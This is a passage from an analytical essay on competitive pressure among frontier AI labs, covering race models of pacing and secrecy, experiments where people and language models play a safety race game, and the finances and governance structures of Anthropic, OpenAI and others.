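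Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Between the two cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag, although joint racing is also possible once models are hidden.

Under the paper's formula, the firms in the example, with *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about one year if the hazard is 6%, and almost six years if it is 10%. If the rivalry is more intense, with *α* = 1.1 and *β* = 1.0, a lead matters much more but joint progress is worth the same, and the limits fall to about ten weeks and ten months, respectively. Secrecy is thus most damaging when pacing is only slightly better than racing, or when a small lead takes a lot of business from the other firm.

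In this version of the model, a capability creates risk only after deployment. That assumption is doubtful because an accident could also happen inside the lab. Including that danger in the model would make secret racing less attractive, at least to a firm that took it seriously.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator. The evaluator would have to share some information with rivals, because reporting only to the lab's own board would not shorten the delay before rivals learn of the lab's progress.

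Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help firms restrain themselves. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. If firms learn of a stop fairly quickly, each is tempted to keep going until it can confirm that the other has stopped, so an agreement to stop on the same day fails. If they learn of it even faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will follow almost at once.

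In one numerical case, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If the unit of time is a year, they can stop together when news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average. Between 7 and 28 months they always race, and below 7 months restraint becomes possible again. The hazard in this case is so high that a disaster would probably come within the first year of racing, so the thresholds mean little for real labs. But the temptation to wait for confirmation seems realistic.

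*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause agreed between countries and finds that the time available to respond to a secret advance shrinks as the pause goes on. This happens because computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats reaches the frozen frontier sooner. The same should apply to companies that keep adding chips during a slowdown.

### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

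Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs that cannot respond to each other during the race. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps that share fixed for the whole takeoff, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends another 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

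A capable model adds risk every month it is in use, and training a stronger one adds risk because nobody knows its properties yet. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both risks. A lab that delays by a month knows more when it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the risks of the models it already has. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard of the takeoff. If safety research taught the labs nothing, this value would be negative, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

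Labs that chose a pace together would lose 0.25% of the value of their future payoff for each month of delay, because they discount later income. They would therefore keep slowing down until another month lowered the hazard by only 0.25%. A lab deciding alone compares different amounts:

- It loses the same 0.25%, plus another 2.5% because a later arrival worsens its odds in the contest for a large commercial prize. Delay costs it 2.75% a month.
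- Its own delay makes only its own system safer, which removes a third of the hazard that a delay by all three labs would remove. The other two labs benefit from this without paying for it. Gan calls the neglected part the hazard externality.

A lab acting alone will therefore accept a month of delay only if the delay is worth at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. This threshold is 33 times the one for labs acting together.

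In the main scenario, racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all the labs instead follow the shared rule that maximises their joint payoff, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 5.8%.

This rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a halt. Progress continues only because each lab's computing power doubles every six months. A government might not tolerate a delay of more than four years. If the rule could delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. The rule sets the pace that is best for the labs. That pace may not be best for society, because the rule leaves out customers' losses from waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

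The contest and the externality reinforce each other. Removing only the contest, as the previous section described, reduces the risk from 75% to 12%. If each lab instead counted all the hazard its own research adds but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%. The share of the gap between racing and the common rule that Gan attributes to the contest therefore depends on which force is removed first. It is 91% if the contest is removed first, 39% if the externality is removed first, and 65% on average.

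### One lab's restraint, open research and audits

Unilateral restraint means holding back without assurance that rivals will do the same. Gan fixes one lab's research share at a low level, lets the other two adjust, and compares the result with that of a rule that holds all three labs to the same low share.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
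|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, one lab achieves between 27% and 30% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. Most of this reduction comes from the lab's own system becoming safer. If the rivals had stayed at 50% while the first lab nearly halted, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their response accounts for only about four points of the 18-percentage-point drop.

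By Gan's formula, slowing down lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 19% if it cuts research to 10%, and to about 1% if it nearly halts. Still, an 18-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe is large. A lab that cared about the public might think it worth the loss, though its investors might not.

When one lab cuts back slightly, its rivals may not slow down. Their response depends on how large the prize is compared with what each surviving lab would be worth without it. In the main scenario the prize is three times as large, which is exactly the ratio at which rivals ignore a small cut. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is more hopeful. In it, a company that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push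 AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Whether restraint spreads therefore depends on how the market divides its rewards.

Gan also finds that open source could slow the labs as much as the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead by moving faster. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together, so it would weigh all of the added danger against the benefit of an earlier arrival. Each lab would then voluntarily choose the same pace as under the common rule.

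The result holds only if labs publish all their research immediately. A lab that delayed publication would regain its head start, and any research it kept private would give it a reason to speed up. The model also ignores the fact that foreign rivals could use the findings. The only danger it considers is AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, so it leaves out what criminals might do with published methods. The result is more useful as evidence of why labs race than as a reason to publish everything.

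The White House accord calls for outside audits but does not limit speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by arriving sooner. But audits could make labs put more effort into safety. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk from racing would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving no computing power for customers. With a 25% safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

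So audits that raised safety spending this much would reduce risk slightly more than one lab nearly halting would, without slowing anyone down. Gan does not estimate whether the accord's audits would raise spending that much. The accord also does not require companies to publish the results, which makes it less useful for reassuring rivals.

### How much depends on the assumed numbers

Gan's percentages belong to a hypothetical scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The 75%, the 18 months, the three companies and a 40% risk under strict regulation all come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both how fast a takeoff would be and how hard alignment is.

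Gan also assumes the 50% research share and fits the strength of the contest to it. The 69 months and the 5.8% are results of the model.

This procedure fails for some inputs, because no strength of contest makes 50% an equilibrium. It fails if the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. The danger is then concentrated in so few months that finishing quickly avoids a lot of exposure, and a lab whose rivals spend 50% on capability research does better by nearly stopping or by racing as fast as it can. If Gan instead keeps the strength of the contest from the main scenario, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months spend the maximum of 95%. The procedure also fails if models already in use create more than about 79% of the hazard, or if a 12-month pause at the start would still leave a risk above about 49%.

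It also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because the labs' impatience and the hazard externality would then push them past 50% even without any contest. Many people would put the chance lower than that. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%, although the surveys did not assume a rapid takeoff, and a rapid takeoff should make the risk higher.

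Gan also reports a less alarming scenario, in which racing carries a 25% risk. A common rule reduces this to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario. The hazard externality now explains more of the gap than the contest does, averaged over the two orders of removal. The main result holds in direction, but the case for a drastic slowdown is weaker.

### Why the models reach different answers

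The pessimism about voluntary restraint in Gan's paper arises partly because labs in its model can't offer to stay slow for as long as their rivals do, or threaten to speed up if rivals cheat. A pledge by all three labs to follow the common pace would collapse, since each would gain by breaking it and the others couldn't respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of such a response can hold a pledge together. Gan's finding about one lab's restraint therefore applies better to a lab that slows down unconditionally than to one that slows down only if others do.

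In Gan's more dangerous scenario, a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months corresponds to an average hazard of about 0.92 a year. Under Fudenberg and Koh's condition, two firms could then sustain pacing unless a year of racing left them with more than 2.5 times the profits of a year of pacing. In the milder scenario, with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threshold falls to 1.2 times, which a fast-growing industry might well exceed. This rough calculation ignores that most of Gan's hazard comes near the end of the takeoff, but it suggests that rivals could restrain each other in the more dangerous scenario and might not in the milder one.

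The firms must also agree about the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they share one correct view of the hazard, but the heads of real labs disagree about it. In the example with cutoffs of 5% and 15%, if one firm believes the hazard is 10% and its rival believes it is 4%, the rival races because it thinks racing is more profitable. The worried firm then races too, because a 10% hazard is too low to justify slowing down when its rival never will. More than two firms can still restrain themselves if they can all see one another, but each additional firm might be sceptical of the danger. Unlike mutual restraint, a legal limit would bind a sceptical firm.

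Even firms that judged the hazard correctly would weigh it only against their own profits. If the true hazard were 4% a year, both firms in the example would race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 33%. An agreement between them would not help, because racing is worth 11 times current profit to each firm, while pacing is worth only 10 times.

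## Experiments on competition and risk-taking

Economic models predict rivals' behaviour from assumptions about what they want, while an experiment can record what people choose in a small race for real money. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is the closest test so far. It turned the SAFE and UNSAFE race of Han and colleagues into an online game for pairs of strangers.

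### A race between two imaginary companies

Each player ran a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The players then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

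A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback. A company that lost the race did not face this risk.

The table shows a player's expected points under two fixed strategies, and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

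| Maximum chance of a setback | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe, against a rival who is always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 56.4% |

A player who always plays Safe against an Unsafe rival expects only about 5 points. At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe therefore has the higher expected score whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player choosing between these two strategies does best by matching the rival, much as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both racing and pacing are possible. But players could also open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, which beats someone who always plays Safe by half a step at little risk. Because of this option, Fernández Domingos and Han calculate, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium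 at any of the three risk levels.

### Two failed predictions and a pattern found afterwards

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. Neither hypothesis held. People played Unsafe almost equally often at the two risk levels, and their choices among gambles did not predict how often they did so.

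The first failure counts against the more hopeful models of voluntary restraint, in which rivals slow down once the danger is large enough. When the maximum risk was 90%, a winner who chose Unsafe as often as the average player had about an even chance of losing everything, yet people still chose it more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model predicts that Unsafe play will nearly vanish at this level if players reliably copy whichever strategy earns the most. The model came close to the human data only when they made this copying much less reliable and added more random experimentation. With only £2 at stake, some players may not have worked out the odds.

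The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results. People chose Unsafe more often in it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for players' backgrounds. About 69% of the players in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player whose own last move was Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. A rival's Safe move made Unsafe less likely, so imitation could support a race to the top as well as a race to the bottom.

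Players who were behind also took more risk, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296 (*p* = 0.048). At that estimate, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 57% chance when one step behind. Without a control for players' first moves, the coefficient was −0.238 and not significant (*p* = 0.113). If a player's own last move was Unsafe, the estimates show players in front as slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again, possibly because people who keep taking risks also tend to get ahead.

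The researchers did not preregister these analyses, which show only associations. A rival's last move responds to earlier moves, so it may partly reflect how the whole race had been going. In the preregistered statistical model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move falls to 0.282 and is just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). I think people probably respond to their rivals in this way, because players in many other repeated games do, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

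The experiment also cannot show whether competition made people more reckless, because every player had a rival and only the maximum risk changed from one version to another. To measure the effect of competition, the experiment would have needed some players to develop the technology alone.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, the same two researchers and a larger team published results from language models playing the game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared 340 people with seven models, each of which supplied 60 sequences of play. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for the models were:

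- 17% for GPT-5-nano
- 22% for Claude Sonnet 5
- 33% for Claude Opus 5
- 54% for GPT-5.4-nano
- 73% to 83% for three Gemini models

A model could have an average close to the human one and still play differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns, and the human players as a group showed all eleven. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of these patterns. GPT-5.4-nano had the average closest to the human one, but about half of its sequences fitted none of the patterns.

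Some models' choices also varied with the risk level far more than people's did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. Gemini 3 Flash chose it 100% of the time at the lowest level and 54% at the highest. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but for GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the two companies.

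Changing a few words in the instructions to describe a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The attitudes to risk that Fernández Domingos and Han measured in human players had almost no relation to how those people played.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate shows the steady rise that some race models predict as competitors are added, though the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

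It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. The seven newer models may well do better. Still, the results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for people when simulating an AI race, and they are not evidence of how cautious the models' developers are.

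### When someone else bears the harm

In the race game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the damage from a lab's accident could fall on the public. Labs might therefore take more risks than the players, or fewer. A selfish player has less reason to be careful when the harm falls on others, but many people who would gamble with their own £2 would hesitate to gamble with someone else's safety.

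Other experiments have tested whether competition weakens that hesitation. In the best known, *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), people chose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from laboratory work and would otherwise have died, so anyone who turned down the money saved one. Some participants decided alone whether to take €10. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and if they agreed on a split, the mouse died. A third group traded in a larger market.

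In Falk and Szech's experiment, 46% of the people who decided alone accepted a mouse's death for €10. Among sellers in the two-person market, 72% accepted it for €10 or less. In the larger market, with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76% and sellers asked for only about €5, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (University of Bonn, 2013) gives Falk and Szech's explanation that traders can share the guilt, see others doing the same, and, in a large market, tell themselves that someone else will trade if they don't. A lab can likewise say that if it doesn't build a dangerous system, someone else will. This may be partly true for a lab, which makes it harder to dismiss as an excuse.

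In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2014) question whether the market was responsible. They point out that the share of mice that died was nearly the same whether people decided alone (45.9%) or bargained in pairs (47.7%), because a deal needed both people to agree. They also argue that deciding alone whether to accept a fixed price is more like ordinary shopping than bargaining is, so the labels "market" and "non-market" could be the wrong way round.

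The low price in the larger market is weak evidence too. In *Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?*, Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2016) ran markets in which each trade cancelled a donation of measles vaccine, and otherwise identical markets in which trades harmed nobody. Prices fell whenever sellers outnumbered buyers, whether or not trades did harm. People's reluctance to do harm showed in the number of trades, which was lower when each trade cancelled a donation.

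The most serious problem is that Falk and Szech's participants made one decision if they were alone but played ten rounds if they were in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two differences. They offered 404 people in Zurich a share of 20 Swiss francs, and anyone who took it cancelled a 60-franc donation towards surgery for a leprosy patient. These are the shares of people willing to do so for 10 francs or less:

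| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition greatly increased the share of people who were willing, but the market had no significant effect. Part of the rise comes from counting each person's least generous choice out of ten. Judged by their median choice, about 57% were willing in each of the two ten-round versions, still well above 41%. Bartling and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who have behaved well in one round feel freer to behave badly in another. If that carries over to AI, it would be a concern even for a lab without rivals, because a lab has to decide whether to hold back with each new model.

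### Forty-five designs for one question

These disagreements show how much a result can depend on the details of one experiment. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) therefore asked many research teams to design their own test of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs online with 18,123 people, randomly assigning each person to a design and to its competitive or control version. About half the designs measured cheating or deception. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competitive version earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. Most of the others measured gifts to charity or to other players.

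Overall, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The pooled effect was −0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: −0.147 to −0.022). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a normal curve, a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than a random person from the control group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

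The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Competition made behaviour worse in eight designs and better in two, and had no clear effect in the other 35. Huber and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new experiment of this kind could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.477 to 0.308. By their figures, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten such designs. One striking result, such as Falk and Szech's, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

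### From participants to companies

Experiments like these can show whether a pressure makes individuals more likely to, for example, copy a rival's risky move, but not how strongly it acts on a company with a board, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. A company's lawyers may block a risk that one person would take for £2. But a decision that involves many people can leave nobody feeling responsible for it, and investors may push for speed.

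The players in the race game were also anonymous and had no way to make an agreement. The heads of frontier labs know one another, can negotiate in public and can ask a government to impose rules on them all, which should make restraint easier than it was in the experiment. But the labs' founders chose to enter a race, unlike the players, who were assigned to one, and people who make that choice may be more willing than most to take risks.

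## What the labs' finances and ownership show

Players in the race experiment competed for £2, but the owners, executives and employees of frontier labs have far more at stake. The companies' accounts show how much of that stake depends on growth.

### The accounts in late 2026

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to file them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it could sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from journalists who have learned what it tells investors. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue (a year's sales at the current rate) at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

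The table covers July to September 2026 unless it gives another date. Anthropic's results come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
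|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Adjusted operating result, which leaves out staff share pay | $10.9 billion loss | About $2.6 billion profit |
| Operating result with share pay included | About $13.5 billion loss | $567 million loss |
| Valuation in November 2026 | $1.25 trillion, in a planned fundraising | $1.5 trillion, at the offering price |
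| Public listing | 2027 at the earliest | 19 November 2026 |

OpenAI's adjusted loss was $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the spring but then made a loss, mainly because it bought computing power on short contracts, which cost more than long ones. The loss also includes $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

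Anthropic had a net loss of $80.75 billion on revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of the loss involved no cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and as the company's value rose, so did the amount it owed on paper. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash flow for the half-year at a positive $3.9 billion.

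OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it had raised $122 billion. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its initial public offering, by Mowshowitz's count. In the offering, it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising $79.4 billion before fees, and existing shareholders sold another $2 billion worth (Anthropic, 2026). Ortutay calls it the largest initial public offering on record.

Alphabet and Meta do not report a separate profit or loss for AI. In 2025 Alphabet earned about $132 billion after tax and spent about $91 billion on capital projects, while Meta earned about $60 billion and spent about $72 billion. Most of each company's capital spending went to data centres and their equipment. xAI, by contrast, lost about $1.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 on revenue of $107 million, Bloomberg reported. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in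 June (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

### How the money could push a lab to hurry

Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. The company's third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year, and at that rate it would take all of Anthropic's revenue for about 13 years to cover the commitments. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years (a schedule assumed here for illustration), they would come to about $90 billion a year. Sales therefore have to keep growing, and rivals are making that harder. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI has been cutting prices too.

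A lab owes the money under these contracts whether it releases a model in March or in June, so the debt alone gives it no reason to rush. The danger is that the lab runs short of cash and needs new investors at a bad time. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from one quarter to the next. If a six-week delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, the company would take in roughly $2.5 billion less each quarter. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could afford several such delays. OpenAI, which loses about $11 billion a quarter before stock compensation, is less able to afford them.

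The commitments can also shrink. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, the company was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, CNBC reported. The two figures cover different periods, but the change suggests that at least some of what labs call commitments are closer to plans.

Anthropic's share prospectus connects money and speed more directly. In Mowshowitz's reading, the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. The prospectus is Anthropic's own account of its incentive, and investors can sue the company over it. Even so, five weeks later Anthropic announced the delay to its next training run without waiting for anyone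 else. A prospectus also has to persuade people to buy shares, and Mowshowitz himself thinks this one understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about risks to everyone else. The description is fair, but it is weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities, because the law requires a prospectus to cover risks to investors.

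Investors can press a lab through votes, contracts or the threat to withhold future funding, and votes matter least. Before the offering, Anthropic's preferred shareholders chose one of its seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the company's charter required either this director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions listed in a secret agreement. The current charter gives that director much less power. There is no public evidence that the investors' director used either version to change a safety decision.

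Money from suppliers may matter more. Parekh reports that $26 billion of the $64 billion Anthropic first planned to raise in its offering was to come from companies in the AI chip supply chain. When a lab expands, a chip company that has invested in it gains both as a shareholder and as a seller. Many of Anthropic's business partners hold non-voting shares, so any influence they have would come through supply contracts and future funding. Such influence is inferred from their position, and no document shows them asking a lab to hurry.

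The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. Investors showed some patience on 30 November, when the shares rose about 7% after the company announced its training delay. One day's trading can't show why. Buyers may have thought a six-week delay would cost little, or liked Amodei's call for a law that would slow rivals too. But the rise is evidence against the assumption that shareholders always punish restraint.

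Employees also have a financial stake in their lab. OpenAI's share pay reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter, about 25% of its revenue. Employees run the company's safety tests, and those with much of their wealth in its shares lose money if a delay lowers its value. Owning shares can also make it costly to object, as it did when OpenAI tied departing employees' shares to agreements not to criticise it. However, Anthropic's donation charges suggest that many of its staff plan to give away part of what they make. It is unknown how much the prospect of wealth affects ordinary decisions inside a lab.

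Altman once called ads in a chatbot "unsettling" and a "last resort", according to Landymore, but OpenAI began showing them in February 2026. By August they were bringing in $1 billion a year, about 2% of the annualised revenue OpenAI reported in October. A company that sells ads earns more when people use its chatbot for longer, which could favour answers that flatter users or keep them talking. Meta and Google have had this incentive for years. It is more relevant to everyday harms to users than to catastrophic accidents, and OpenAI still earns far less from ads than from business customers, who now bring in more than half of its revenue.

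### What the law lets a board do

An ordinary American company has more legal freedom to hold back than people often assume. Its directors must serve the company and its shareholders, but courts rarely second-guess a business decision if the directors made it carefully and had no personal interest in it. A board could defend a long delay as a way to avoid lawsuits or protect the brand.

The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, so a shareholder who lost money from a delay would find it even harder to win in court. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This corporate structure protects directors who want to be careful,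 but it does little to compel the others, because members of the public can't sue a board for neglecting the purpose and only shareholders with a large enough stake can.

OpenAI reached this form in stages, beginning as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest backers. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. This worked somewhat like the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues modelled, but a cap of 100 times the investment would have mattered only after an extraordinary success.

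In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes what the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept:

- It owns 26% of the company.
- It can appoint and remove every director.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum with California's attorney general.

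These are strong powers, but the chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also has much to lose, since its 26% stake in the $1.25 trillion company is worth $325 billion. As partial safeguards, the chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, observes the company's board without a vote.

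Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors, so public shareholders can't outvote them on those matters.

The trust's four-to-three majority on the board is less secure than it looks, because one of its four seats belongs to a "designated" director whose appointment or removal can be put to a vote of employees. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can refuse and call the vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on the board's nominating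 committee, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. The founders' three directors and one whom employees preferred would together form a majority. This appears to be what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Vacancies can weaken the trust further. In October 2026, before the offering, the trust had filled only three of its four seats, so the board was split evenly between the trust's directors and the others. According to loops, the charter at that time let the chief executive break ties.

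It is also unclear which decisions would reach the trust's directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the company to bring the release of a dangerous model to the board. The trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

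Google DeepMind has no comparable structure. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the lab's founders spent years negotiating for more independence until Google ended the talks in 2021, as The Wall Street Journal reported. DeepMind is now a division of a listed company in which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta, which was considering a record $95 billion share sale in October 2026 to pay for its AI expansion, according to a headline on KSL. Neither the buyers of those shares nor anyone at Meta could force Zuckerberg to speed up or slow down.

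### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The hardest test of any of these structures came in November 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole organisation and had a duty to the mission, with no obligation to maximise investors' returns. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nobody disputed its legal power to do this.

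Microsoft, investors and employees also had leverage. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, though it had no seat on the board. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, though he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

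One explanation is that money decided the outcome. Employees stood to lose a payout, worth millions of dollars for some, and Microsoft's offer let them leave without giving up their careers. The board could dismiss a chief executive, but standing by that decision would have left the company with almost no employees.

Another explanation is that the board handled Altman's firing badly. It gave staff no examples of what he had done. Sutskever later testified that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, has said that staff believed the only choices were Altman's return or the destruction of the company, and that some feared retaliation if they didn't support him. People who felt that way might have signed even if they owned no shares.

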